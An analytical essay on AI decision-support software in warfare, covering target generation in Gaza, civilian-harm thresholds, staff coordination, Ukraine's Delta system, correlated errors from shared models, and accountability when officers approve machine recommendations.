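The law of war does not require an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they lacked the capacity to attack more. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. When finding targets was slow, armies attacked far fewer than the law allowed, whether they meant to or not. He and Shany argue that mass production of targets closes this gap, so an army can cause far more destruction without breaking any rule.

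The argument is easier to test if the limits on an army are written out:

$$\text{attacks}=\min(L,\,K,\,M,\,W)$$

Four things limit how many targets an army attacks: how many lawful targets exist, how many its staff can find, how many its available aircraft and bombs can strike, and how many its leaders want to strike. Software raises the number that staff can find. This leads to more attacks only if that number was the lowest of the four, and only until the army reaches the next limit.

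Proportionality does little to stop the increase, because commanders apply the rule to each attack separately. Suppose a strike would kill two civilians and its military advantage justifies those deaths. Ten thousand such strikes would kill 20,000 civilians, but each would be as lawful as the first.

A defender of the existing law could reply that the 10,000 strikes are not alike. Killing a rocket commander matters more than killing the last recruit on the list, so two civilian deaths may be excessive for the recruit even if they were not for the rocket commander. That is correct, and a commander who reconsidered the advantage of each strike would approve fewer of them further down the list. But a commander who applies one fixed limit on civilian deaths to all junior fighters does not reconsider it.

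Shereshevsky and Shany explore, as one remedy, a stricter rule for strikes assisted by decision-support software. The law could presume such a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed number, or allow it only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that "high-value" is hard to define, and that the defending side might respond by placing more of its fighters among civilians. An army could also try to avoid a rule tied to software by describing its system as merely a database, which is how the Israeli military already describes Lavender. A limit that applied however the army found the target would be harder to evade.

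Supporters of the software expect faster targeting to save lives. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told The Washington Post that the faster Israel destroys enemy capabilities, the shorter a war will be and the fewer casualties it will cause. By then, the war in Gaza had lasted 14 months, and health officials there had counted 45,000 dead. Those figures don't support his prediction, although the war might have lasted longer without the software.

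### Whether Gaza would have suffered less without the software

Shereshevsky says his argument is theoretical. He leaves open whether an urban war between bitter enemies would be much less destructive without such software, or whether states would attack as widely as human capacity allowed. Israel's earlier campaigns in Gaza allow a rough comparison, using totals from +972 Magazine.

| Campaign | Days | Targets struck | Targets per day |
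|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

Intelligence officers told the magazine that Israel ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In those wars *K* seems to have been the smallest limit, as the restraint argument supposes. But the officers' account of 2021 is hard to reconcile with Kochavi's statement that the machine was already producing 100 new targets a day. Either many of those targets had little military value, or one of the two accounts is wrong.

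In 2023 the stock of prepared targets ran low again, and two people familiar with the operation told the Post that AI allowed the bombing to continue without interruption. A stock that lasts three weeks at 100 to 200 targets a day would last only five to ten days at the 2023 rate. By mid-December Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The software therefore probably prolonged the bombing, though advancing ground troops would have found some new targets without it.

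The software explains much less of the bombing in the opening days. Israel struck 2,687 targets in the first five days, about 537 a day, before the stock of prepared targets had run low. The military classed 1,329 of them as "power targets", a category that includes residential towers and public buildings. Officers told +972 Magazine that Israel bombs such buildings mainly to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. Finding a tower block doesn't require machine learning. One former intelligence official said that Hamas has something in every building in Gaza, so anyone who wants to turn a high-rise into a target can do so. By then, the biggest change was in *W*, the amount of destruction that Israel's leaders wanted.

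The death tolls suggest that both causes contributed. A United Nations inquiry counted 2,251 Palestinian deaths in the 2014 war, about 44 a day. By 11 November 2023, the toll in the new war was 11,078, about 317 a day, or roughly seven times the earlier rate. Israel was striking about four times as many targets a day, and slightly less than twice as many people died per target.

The decision to make every junior fighter a target contributed to the fourfold rise in targets, and the software may have too. Looser limits and the bombing of homes are more likely causes of the extra deaths per target than the software. The number of families that lost ten or more members rose from 20 in the whole of the 2014 war to at least 312 in the first five weeks of the new one, a much steeper rise than in deaths overall. These comparisons are crude because the tolls include fighters and people who died in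 ground combat.

Lavender may have mattered most for junior fighters. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war, so an order to kill them all at home would have been very hard to carry out without a way to name and locate them. But the officers' dates are hard to reconcile. Another officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior members lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. If so, most of that bombing happened before the army approved wholesale use of Lavender's list, and *M* had replaced *K* as the limit.

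Without the software, Israel might have stopped bombing earlier, trained more analysts, or bombed whole districts knowing less about who was in them. A shortage of identified targets restrains an army only if it is unwilling to bomb without them, and armies destroyed cities long before they had software to list targets.

### Civilian deaths as a number

Target lists and limits on civilian harm both turn a judgement about killing into a number. Critics argue that this makes it impossible to apply the rule of proportionality, which requires a reasonable commander, acting in good faith, to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The two have no common unit. Software can estimate deaths, but the military value of killing a particular platoon leader this week depends on the purpose of the operation. When a screen shows a precise figure for civilian harm, officers may concentrate on it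 and neglect to weigh it against the military advantage.

The critics trace the habit to Vietnam. American forces there used the Hamlet Evaluation System to score villages on government control and enemy presence. Its inputs were subjective and sometimes manipulated, but its results looked exact. People later used the term "McNamara fallacy" for managing a war by what staff can count and ignoring the rest. In the same period, American analysts began to estimate the unintended damage from planned attacks, at first mainly to buildings and later to people. After 2001, staffs used computer models of blast effects and tables of population density for these estimates.

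American commanders also had a cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which they needed a superior's permission to strike. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, said in an interview quoted by +972 Magazine that the value was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level enemy commander. A strike that would kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of Central Command. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018.

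American commanders used their value to determine when to consult someone senior. In Gaza a similar number seems to have served as advance approval. One officer told +972 Magazine that a directive called "Collateral Damage 5" allowed him and his colleagues to strike every target where the strike would kill five civilians or fewer. An official who had worked on earlier operations said that superiors would not always have approved a strike on a house with that rating. When the number becomes a standing permission, nobody has to ask what killing a particular fighter would achieve. A limit can also act as an anchor, making 12 expected deaths look moderate when the limit is 15.

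The estimate may also be badly wrong. A soldier told the Post that his unit had to assess a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts used the phones connecting to a nearby tower to estimate how many people were still in a district, then divided that number by how many normally lived there. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the system showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

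Suppose 10,000 people normally live in a district and the phone count gives an estimate of 2,000 remaining. The occupancy rate is 20 per cent, and the light is green. But if the count misses half of those present, because they are children or have dead batteries, 4,000 people remain and the rate is 40 per cent. The average also hides differences between buildings, since one full building and four empty ones have the same average as five that are each a fifth full. Buildings in a green district may also still have people inside. If each of the 50 buildings normally houses 40 people, an occupancy of 20 per cent means 400 people are in them.

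Human Rights Watch (2024) warns that estimates from phone data could lead commanders to wrongly conclude that few or no civilians are present. The error is likely to be largest where the fighting is worst, because Israel had cut Gaza's power lines and the war had wrecked much of its phone network. The soldier said that without AI the army might have phoned residents to ask who was home, which would have been slower but more accurate.

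Defenders of estimates can argue that the alternative is a commander's good sense, which may be poor after a week without sleep. B. told +972 Magazine that he trusted statistics far more than the judgement of a soldier who had just lost a friend. Staff can also check an estimate against what happened. If they forecast five deaths per strike and 1,200 people die in 100 strikes, the method is wrong and they can correct it. They can't do this with a hunch, because it leaves no record. Numerical limits can also restrain force. When the American threshold for a target was zero expected civilian deaths, officers needed a superior's permission for any strike on him that they expected to kill a civilian. B. found that a limit of five expected civilian deaths protected families at home.

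The IDF told the Post that its tools have, if anything, reduced civilian harm and made human decisions more accurate. Mimran, who thinks Western armies must adopt such tools, was less sure. He called them a game-changer for pace but not for quality.

B.'s defence is incomplete, because grieving and angry people also chose the threshold and the limits. He described superiors shouting for more targets, and another officer thought the policy on civilian deaths had "an element of revenge". A program applies such a policy uniformly to thousands of cases, including those in which an officer might have hesitated. The threshold and the limits therefore constrain the officers who work under them much more than the commanders who set them.

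Estimates of civilian deaths would do more to restrain commanders if staff counted the dead afterwards and reported how wrong the estimates were, though counting is difficult in territory that an army does not control. Staff could also add up the estimates before the attacks. A commander who approves 200 strikes in a day, each expected to kill four civilians, may not otherwise see that the expected total is 800.

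## Coordination between headquarters, staffs and units

Different sections of the division's headquarters produce the target list, the supply plan and the course of action for the bridge, and the staff has to make them fit together. If the artillery plans to shell the far bank until 5 a.m. but the boats land there at 4.45, the two plans may each be sound, but together they will get soldiers killed. Preventing such conflicts is a large part of a staff's work, and it is easy to overlook when software drafts the plans.

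### What a staff does besides producing information

No commander can absorb all the information that bears on a battle, so armies divide it among staff sections. Each section keeps a running estimate, a continually updated judgement of what its subject, such as intelligence or fuel, means for the mission. War on the Rocks describes the running estimate as the basic unit of staff work. While producing these estimates, officers also reconcile conflicting accounts, negotiate between units and build a shared understanding of the plan.

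At the bridge, the intelligence section might think the garrison is leaving because trucks have driven away, while the artillery section reports that the shelling is as heavy as ever. A program could combine the two reports into a 60 per cent chance of withdrawal, which would hide the possibility that one unit is replacing another. An officer who asked both sections about their reports might learn that the trucks left yesterday and the shelling is from this morning, so a fresh unit has probably replaced the old one.

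Units often negotiate over scarce equipment. If two battalions want the same 20 boats, their officers may agree that one gets the boats first and the other gets first call on the artillery at noon. A program could find this bargain if somebody had entered what each battalion would accept, but officers often discover what they would accept only by arguing. The agreement also creates a commitment, because the battalion that agreed to wait for the boats now expects the artillery.

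Officers who have argued through a plan know why it takes the form it does, so when something goes wrong, they can tell which parts they may change without disrupting a neighbouring unit's plan. A battalion that receives the finished plan by email may not know the reasons behind it or which parts are safe to change.

Software can do some of the reconciling, since it can detect that two reports disagree and compare their dates. It can also suggest bargains, though officers still have to commit their units to them. Shared understanding is the most likely to be lost, because staff develop it while doing work that the software removes. A headquarters could rebuild it, for example by having each section explain the software's plan to the others, but this would use up some of the time saved.

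According to War on the Rocks, the US Army found that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need because existing staffs present raw data instead of analysis. Officers who spend the night making slides build little shared understanding, and they might talk to each other more if software made the slides.

In *Command* (2019), the British sociologist Anthony King goes further and treats much of this work as command itself. He compares generals who led divisions in the twentieth and twenty-first centuries and argues that command became collective as operations grew more complex, with generals sharing decisions with deputies, staff officers and subordinate commanders. If King is right, an army that replaces part of a staff removes some of the people who command, as well as their helpers. His historical cases and studies of Western headquarters show how much generals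 now depend on others, but not how many people such a group needs or how well it would work if more of the analysis were automated.

### How Ukrainian units share targets

Ukraine has the best-documented wartime example of units coordinating through a shared picture of the battlefield. Its Delta system began as a digital map that the volunteer group Aerorozvidka built for soldiers fighting Russian-backed forces in the east. Before that, according to the New York Times report *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), drone crews passed sightings to the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often gone by the time anyone could fire.

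In the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, Chief Warrant Officer James Andreasen, an American helicopter instructor who spent six months with the US group assisting Ukraine, explains how units now share targets. An image-recognition program called Avengers detects a probable vehicle in one crew's drone video. A person checks the detection, labels it only as precisely as the evidence allows, and publishes it to a shared map with its coordinates, time, image and source. Every user with permission then sees it. The commander responsible for that area can attack with any suitable weapon available, because superiors have delegated the authority in advance.

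Higher headquarters still set priorities, boundaries and restrictions and can redirect the effort, but they don't have to relay every report. Andreasen writes that in the US Army a report typically goes up to an intelligence section and then to a headquarters that ranks it, before an order goes down to a unit with a weapon. Soldiers may have to retype the coordinates from one system into another along the way.

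Méheut and Konovalova watched an attack of this sort from an underground command post. A duty officer logged a Russian soldier's position, which marked it on the map for all nearby units. The first drone missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units. The reporters don't mention a higher headquarters ordering those teams to help.

Some of the coordination needs no machine learning. Delta's Mission Control application is a shared schedule, much like a spreadsheet, in which drone crews enter when, where and why they will fly. This helps them avoid jamming each other or competing for the same radio frequencies. Crews used it to plan about 106,000 missions a month, according to *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a study by the Washington research centre CSIS.

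Ukraine's artillery also uses GIS Arta and Kropyva, two applications built by volunteers. In *How Ukraine's War is Reshaping C4ISR for the Modern Battlefield*, Bondar (2025) credits them with greatly reducing the time from detection to strike by linking observers, drones and guns. Kropyva exchanges data with Delta, but CSIS found that the two were not fully integrated, so units did not all have the same picture of the battlefield. In August 2025, the defence minister ordered every level of the Defence Forces to use Delta as the "sole source for data exchange", as Censor.NET reported in *DELTA system to be implemented at all levels of Defense Forces*.

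### How much of the speed comes from software

A battalion chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova that artillery once took at least 20 minutes to fire after a unit reported an enemy position, and now takes three to five. This is one officer's estimate, and the number of drones and the rules for using them changed over the same period. Delegating authority to local commanders might explain much of the gain. If firing takes four minutes and a report must first pass through four offices that take four minutes each, the total is 20 minutes. Letting the local commander decide would cut it to four, even if nobody worked faster. The shared map helps by giving that commander enough information to decide.

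Andreasen also reports that in a recent exercise in Germany, a Ukrainian group about the size of a platoon stopped an American armoured brigade. The Ukrainians had experienced drone crews, electronic warfare teams and delegated authority as well as Delta, so the exercise can't show what Delta contributed. Andreasen writes as an informed advocate who wants the US Army to license the system.

The order of events suggests that software did not create Ukraine's decentralised command. Bondar writes that early in the war Ukraine's leaders gave small units and junior officers wide autonomy because central orders could not contain rapid Russian advances along a front of more than 1,000 kilometres. Delta had only about 50 registered users when the invasion began in February 2022, according to TechRadar's *Better than Palantir*. The system probably sped up an existing way of fighting, so an army that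 bought Delta but still sent every decision up the chain would probably not get the same result.

Delta's early use near Kyiv was fairly centralised. Yaroslav Honchar, a co-founder of Aerorozvidka, worked from a headquarters in the nearly encircled city and used Delta to find weak points in the Russian columns for Ukrainian troops to attack. A headquarters can use Delta's map to direct lieutenants, who can also use it to act without orders.

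### The brigade commander who can see a platoon

A commander who can watch every unit will be tempted to direct them all. This weakens mission command, which leaves the choice of method to subordinates. Modern War Institute's *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem* points out that a brigade commander with live drone video can watch events that once only a junior commander on the ground would have seen. The brigade commander can also send instructions almost instantly, which may create an illusion of control.

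Each intervention can seem reasonable. A colonel who sees a tank behind the wood that a platoon is about to enter should warn the lieutenant. But if the colonel also orders the platoon to go left, the colonel makes a decision that the lieutenant is usually better placed to make. The video does not show that two soldiers are hurt or that the platoon is nearly out of anti-tank rockets.

A colonel can't make every platoon's choices. In a brigade with 30 platoons, each facing an important choice every 20 minutes, there are 90 choices an hour. A colonel who spends two minutes on each can make 30 of them and will have no time left to run the brigade. The lieutenants have to make the other 60, but they don't know in advance which ones the colonel will take, so some will wait for instructions that never come.

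Lieutenants whose superiors often overrule them may also learn to wait for orders. This might go unnoticed while the network works, but once jamming cuts the link, the platoon depends on an officer who has had little practice at deciding alone.

Central control is sometimes right. Sometimes only a higher headquarters knows that a friendly patrol is behind the target, and it may need to ration a few long-range missiles among several brigades. Mission command has always allowed for such limits on subordinates' freedom to act. A brigade could let the colonel see everything but specify when the colonel may bypass the battalion and company commanders, such as to prevent an attack on friendly troops. It could also count how often orders skip a level before and after it introduces the software. None of the published accounts of Delta provides such a count, so the threat to mission command is plausible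 but has not been measured.

Pushing decisions down creates a different difficulty, because smaller units may lack the staff to interpret the data they receive. Modern War Institute's *Data Defeat* observes that a higher headquarters has a team to turn data into understanding, while a company commander may receive drone video, satellite images, electronic warfare reports and several chat rooms without such a team. Ukrainian units deal with this partly by filtering. The operator in Andreasen's account watches 30 video feeds chosen from a much larger pool, which is still a lot for one person. An army that gives company commanders the authority to act on all this information may also have to give them people to interpret it.

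### Three checks or the same check three times

Staffs at different levels often check the same report. If a battalion, a brigade and a division each miss 10 per cent of errors, and they miss them independently, all three will miss the same error only 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three accept the same model's answer, they may all miss it 10 per cent of the time, which is a hundred times as often.

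Most real cases fall between these two. Let *p* be the chance that one check fails, *n* the number of checks, and *c* the share of cases in which all of them depend on the same thing and so succeed or fail together. Then:

$$P(\text{all fail})=c\,p+(1-c)\,p^{n}$$

If the three headquarters depend on the same model in only a fifth of cases, all three fail about 2.1 per cent of the time. This is about 21 times the rate for independent checks, so even modest sharing greatly reduces the benefit of checking three times.

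Avengers illustrates how this could matter in war. Ukraine's defence ministry reports that it identifies 70 per cent of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes. At that rate, it would miss 30 out of 100 visible vehicles, and every unit that relied on it would miss the same 30. If three observers each missed 30 per cent independently, only about three vehicles would be missed by all of them. Ukrainian soldiers review what Avengers detects, but that review can't find vehicles it never flagged, so somebody also has to watch some of the video without its help.

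A shared system can make one report look like several. If three headquarters forward the same drone sighting, a fourth may think it has three confirmations. Delta labels each object on its map with the name or handle of the person or crew that reported it, so an analyst can check whether the three reports came from one drone. Delta needed such safeguards because, according to TechRadar, poor verification let inaccurate entries accumulate in its early years, and commanders struggled to tell which reported equipment was really there.

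Separate human checks are less independent than the figure of 0.1 per cent implies. Officers at all three headquarters went to the same schools and often read the same intelligence summary, so they may make the same error even when no software is involved. A shared map also makes errors easier to correct, because one analyst can relabel a vehicle for everyone, while a correction to a paper report may not reach everyone who read the original.

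Headquarters need to agree on some facts even at the risk of sharing an error. Two battalions with different versions of the boundary between them, for example, may fire on each other. Headquarters have less need to agree on what the enemy intends, and a brigade that reaches its own view before seeing the division's can sometimes catch the division's mistake. A second model may not provide this independence if it was trained on the same data as the first, but a patrol sent to look at a reported vehicle probably would.

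### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence that software can shrink a staff comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history, "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

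The comparison covers how efficiently people handled targets, from finding them to assigning them to a firing unit. Probasco doesn't publish the performance measure, so readers can't tell whether it was targets per hour, minutes per target or something else. The paper also doesn't compare how many targets each group misidentified or how many civilians its attacks would have harmed.

The conditions were also very different, because the Scarlet Dragon exercises progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets, while the 2003 cell worked in a war against an enemy who moved, hid and shot back. The two headcounts may not cover the same jobs either. The 2,000 are the staff that a cell benefited from, and may include people who collected and processed intelligence. The 20 are only the people in a cell, and exclude the companies that built and maintained Maven. At least 21 companies took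 part, and possibly as many as 70.

The claim that 20 people do the work of 2,000 is too broad. The corps showed that a small cell could do one part of a headquarters' work very efficiently in an exercise. It did not show that a headquarters could cut 99 per cent of its staff and still settle disputes over boats or keep two battalions from shelling each other.

Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour about whether to attack targets. If 20 people shared that work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, which would leave little time to call another unit.

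### Where the people go

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) argue that machine learning makes prediction in war easier and so raises the value of its complements, good data and clear judgement. For instance, a forecast of fuel use helps little if the battalions send in bad figures, or if nobody has decided which battalion should go short.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) expect greater reliance on AI to bring organisational friction and make people more important in war. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Jon Lindsay (2023) argues that automation works best when a task has clear inputs and outputs, plenty of past examples, quick feedback, and a stable, agreed goal. Companies create these institutional conditions with common standards, contracts and stable procedures, but in war an enemy tries to disrupt them.

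This helps explain why results are uneven across military tasks. Scheduling drone flights fits Lindsay's conditions well because crews broadly agree that two drones should not jam each other, but deciding which battalion most needs the boats fits them badly. Exercises also fit the conditions better than wars do, because the organisers know where the practice targets are and can tell the developers what the software missed.

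Lindsay predicts that even mundane uses of AI will make armed forces more reliant on people, because someone has to maintain the data, repair the software and settle disputes over how to use it. The history of Maven partly supports his prediction. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. Delta similarly depends on mobile training teams, information centres in eight cities and frequent updates, with more than 30 releases in 2022.

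But many of these people don't have to work in a headquarters, and one team of developers can serve dozens of headquarters. A staff near the front could therefore shrink while the organisation behind it became more complicated. Neither work establishes whether the total number of people rises or falls.

War on the Rocks argues for smaller staffs, based on the speed of the planning software at Nellis. It proposes that headquarters cut the people who produce information and largely keep those who coordinate it, challenge it and answer for it. A smaller headquarters needs less equipment, emits fewer radio signals and can move more easily. Ukrainian command posts have already become much smaller, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Dynamic Support Relationships*. Bondar's account suggests that survival was a strong motive, since both sides have used precision weapons to destroy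 headquarters.

The difficulty of coordinating a staff depends on how many sections it has, as well as how many people. If every section has to reconcile its work with every other, *n* sections have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 relationships to manage. Ten sections have 45, and adding cyber and space sections raises this to 66. Halving the people in each section leaves half as many people to manage the same 66 relationships. Merging sections reduces the number of relationships, but then one officer has to understand several specialties.

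War on the Rocks warns that compressing a headquarters staff removes redundancy. Suppose a headquarters has eight essential jobs, and each officer has a 10 per cent chance of being dead, sick or out of contact. With one officer per job, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one job is uncovered. With two per job, the chance falls to about 8 per cent, although a peacetime count of hours worked would make the second officer look unnecessary.

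This calculation assumes that officers become unavailable independently, but one missile can kill all 16 if they share a tent. Two posts with eight officers each would keep a spare for every job and would each be harder to find, but they would have to coordinate over radio links that the enemy can detect or jam. Software could help the two posts keep the same records, but they would still need 16 officers between them. An army that adopted the software to cut staff would have to give up some of the protection.

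An army that followed the plan to cut producers and keep experts would also need a new way to train future experts, because many of today's experts learned their trade as junior producers. War on the Rocks sensibly suggests trying the plan in one headquarters first. The trial would be much more informative if its organisers sometimes cut the network and removed a section chief without warning.

### Allies with different systems and rules

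Coordination is harder still when the headquarters belong to different countries. During NATO's 2011 campaign in Libya, the United States flew roughly 80 per cent of the surveillance and refuelling missions, and the alliance relied on American networks and specialists to process the surveillance data. Finabel (2026), a European organisation for cooperation between armies, adds that allied commands learned to use one sensor's findings to direct other sensors and strikes, but took months to do so. It attributes the remaining gaps to incompatible systems, national restrictions on sharing intelligence, and reliance on voluntary contributions.

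Common data standards can solve much of the technical problem. Connecting every pair among 15 systems would take 105 translators, but only 15 if each system translated into one common format. Delta follows NATO standards, and in 2023 it proved compatible with 15 systems from ten countries. It has since exchanged data with TOPAZ, the Polish system that controls howitzers Ukraine uses.

Governments may still refuse to share a system that works. Ukraine built its own platform, Delta, partly to keep sovereign control of it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A NATO spokeswoman told the defence publisher Janes that the alliance had not adopted Delta but could use it to plan joint operations. Germany is to become the first partner country with access to Delta, according to UA.News' *W systemie bojowym DELTA uruchomiono funkcję śledzenia dostaw sprzętu na pozycje*.

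Secrecy can also stop parts of a force from sharing information, even when their software is compatible. Andreasen notes that when American staff put information on a classified network, it may be hidden from both coalition partners and the American company commander who needs it. Maven can show each user only what that person's role and clearance allow, which helped NATO members join a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. Allies can then work on one platform, but they may not realise that they are looking at different pictures. An ally who sees a farmhouse with no marker on the map can't tell whether the farmhouse is empty or the marker is too secret to display.

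Armies that share a data format can also mean different things by the same label. One army might label a target "confirmed" after a single drone sighting, while another requires a second source. Even if the software transmits the label correctly, the receiving army may misjudge how well the target has been verified unless it also gets the evidence.

Rules on the use of force cause similar trouble. A program might assign the nearest battery to attack a rocket launcher in a village, even if that battery belongs to an ally whose government forbids attacks in villages. The battery refuses, the request goes to another unit, and the launcher drives off. Planners could enter each country's restrictions into the program, but some depend on judgement, such as a rule that allows an attack only if troops are in immediate danger. A liaison officer who knows the ally's commander can often find out in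 advance how the commander is likely to respond to a request.

Some of these differences are worth keeping, because an ally with its own sensors and analysts may catch an error that every American headquarters shares. NATO is now integrating its own AI model into Delta, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026). If allies came to rely on the same models as well as the same data formats, they would agree more often and more quickly, but their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right.

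## Who judges and who answers for the decision

When one country's software recommends a target and another country's officer approves the strike, the officer has legally made the decision, but it is less clear how much judgement the officer exercised. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, illustrates this with a fictional case.

At 2.47 a.m. an Australian officer receives a recommendation from a model supplied by a partner country. The officer has never met the partner's analysts, who spent sixteen hours building a record of the target's movements. The screen shows a confidence score of 0.94. The officer has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice. The officer asks whether the partner's standard or Australia's applies, thinks of a question for the partner's intelligence cell, and approves the strike.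 It goes as planned, but the officer keeps thinking about it for six months.

### What makes an approval the officer's own

An officer who approves a recommendation exercises their own judgement if, had the recommendation been wrong, they could have discovered this and would then have refused it. To do so, the officer needs access to the reasons for the recommendation, enough time to consider them, the competence to assess them, and real power to refuse.

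The Australian officer has little access to the reasons for the recommendation because the screen shows a score without the intercepts, video or informants behind it. The 0.94 might mean that 94 of every 100 such targets were correct. It might also mean that this man closely resembles known fighters, or that the model assigns a high probability to an object in a picture being a truck. Even if the first meaning, the most useful one, is right, the officer learns only how often such recommendations are wrong, not whether this one is.

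The analysts had 16 hours, while the officer has 90 seconds, which is enough time to ask a question or two but not to check the answers. The officer presumably knows the law of war and the operation, but assessing the recommendation also takes some knowledge of the model's usual mistakes. An officer who knew that the model often mistook farm workers for lookouts could at least ask whether there was a farm nearby.

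The power to refuse is the hardest condition to judge from outside. The article ends by reminding officers that they can say no, and legally they can. But an officer who refuses may have to explain why a target escaped, with only a doubt as justification, while an officer who approves has to explain the decision only if the strike goes wrong. In a headquarters that treats the two so differently, officers have little power to refuse in practice.

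The conditions depend on one another. If a recommendation is mistaken, the chance that the officer's review stops it is roughly:

$$P(\text{stop})=r\times t\times c\times p$$

Here *r* is the chance that the material shown to the officer contains a sign of the mistake, *t* that the officer has time to reach it, *c* that the officer then recognises it, and *p* that the officer then refuses. If each is 0.9, the review stops 66 per cent of mistaken strikes. If *r* falls to 0.1 because the officer sees only a score, it stops 7 per cent. Training the officer to recognise every sign they reach would raise that only to 8 per cent.

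The officer still decided to trust the score and the people who produced it. Commanders constantly make decisions like that, and they can make them well. An officer who had seen the model's test results, and knew that they came from similar terrain, would have good grounds for relying on it. That officer would be responsible for the decision to rely on the model, but the judgement that this man was a fighter would belong mainly to the analysts and the people who trained the model. An inquiry that examines only who approved the strike will miss most of the people behind that judgement.

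### Feeling too little blame and getting too much

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, argued in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that software can act as a "moral buffer" by distancing users from their actions and letting them feel that the machine made the decision. An abstract button label, such as "accept item 14", makes this easier than a label stating that a person will be killed.

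Dobos and colleagues describe the buffer as often unconscious. An officer who acts on personal judgement and kills the wrong people has to live with that choice, whereas one who followed a program can place some of the blame on the program and on the superiors who authorised its use. An officer may therefore defer to the program for self-protection, even when personal judgement would serve the mission better. This differs from automation bias, because the officer may not think the program is any more accurate.

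*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology. If the Australian officer's strike had hit a wedding, investigators would have found the officer's name on the approval but no one identified as responsible for the score.

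The same officer could experience both, feeling too little responsibility before the strike and receiving too much of it afterwards.

Philosophers have also worried that nobody can justly be blamed for what a machine does. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that people can be held responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough. When a machine keeps learning, its makers and users may be unable to do either, which leaves what he called a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered blaming the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine, and rejected all three because the programmer could not foresee everything the weapon would do, the commander did not choose its targets, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. He thought a just war requires somebody to answer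 for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

Matthias and Sparrow thought that blame requires control. Decision support seems to meet this requirement because a person approves every attack, but that person controls the decision only if they have the reasons, time and power to refuse. If they don't, the army avoids a responsibility gap by making them a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a decision they didn't control.

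Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the responsibility gap into four in a 2021 paper, and a remedy for one may leave the others open. After a mistaken strike, there may be nobody who deserves blame. The officer may be unable to explain the decision to the people it harmed. The public may be unable to get an explanation from the government. Even before the strike, people who build or use the system may take less care because they don't feel responsible for its results. A good log of sources and approvals would help with the explanations, but it might also show that everyone acted reasonably, which would still leave nobody to blame.

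In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This is some evidence that accountability makes people check more carefully, and it supports holding officers to account where they have something to check. Punishing the Australian officer for a fault in sources that never appeared on the screen would not help the next officer find such a fault, and would give that officer a reason to refuse everything or leave the job.

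### How far command responsibility reaches

Defenders of the present system reply that commanders have always answered for people and tools they do not fully understand. A general cannot explain how every fuse works or vouch for every corporal, yet nobody says this creates a responsibility gap. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that Australia has ratified and the United States has not, set out the rules on command responsibility. Superiors answer for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or should have expected it from the information they had, and did not take feasible steps to prevent or punish it. The Cove treats this as customary law and as the legal basis for holding commanders responsible for strikes that software recommends.

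The reply holds for careless commanders but is weaker when everybody was careful. A commander who fields a system without asking for its test results, or keeps using it after a run of mistakes, can't plead ignorance of machine learning.

Command responsibility concerns breaches by subordinates, and a program's mislabelling of a man is not a war crime. If the analysts, the lawyer and the officer all acted honestly on the label, there may be no breach for a superior to answer for. The officer has separate duties under Article 57 of the same protocol, which requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take feasible precautions, though little is feasible in 90 seconds. "Those who plan" could include a staff officer who set the 90-second limit or chose the score at which targets appear on the screen.

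A commander may also know the error rate without knowing which targets are wrong. If a score of 0.94 means a 94 per cent chance that a target is correct, and mistakes are independent, an officer who approves 50 such targets should expect three to be wrong, with a 95 per cent chance that at least one is. The officer has good evidence for each approval, even though the set almost certainly contains a mistake. Lawyers examine each attack separately, as they do with proportionality, so the likelihood of a mistake somewhere in the set may not count against any of the 50. Human informants create the same problem on a smaller scale, because they seldom supply that many targets in a night.

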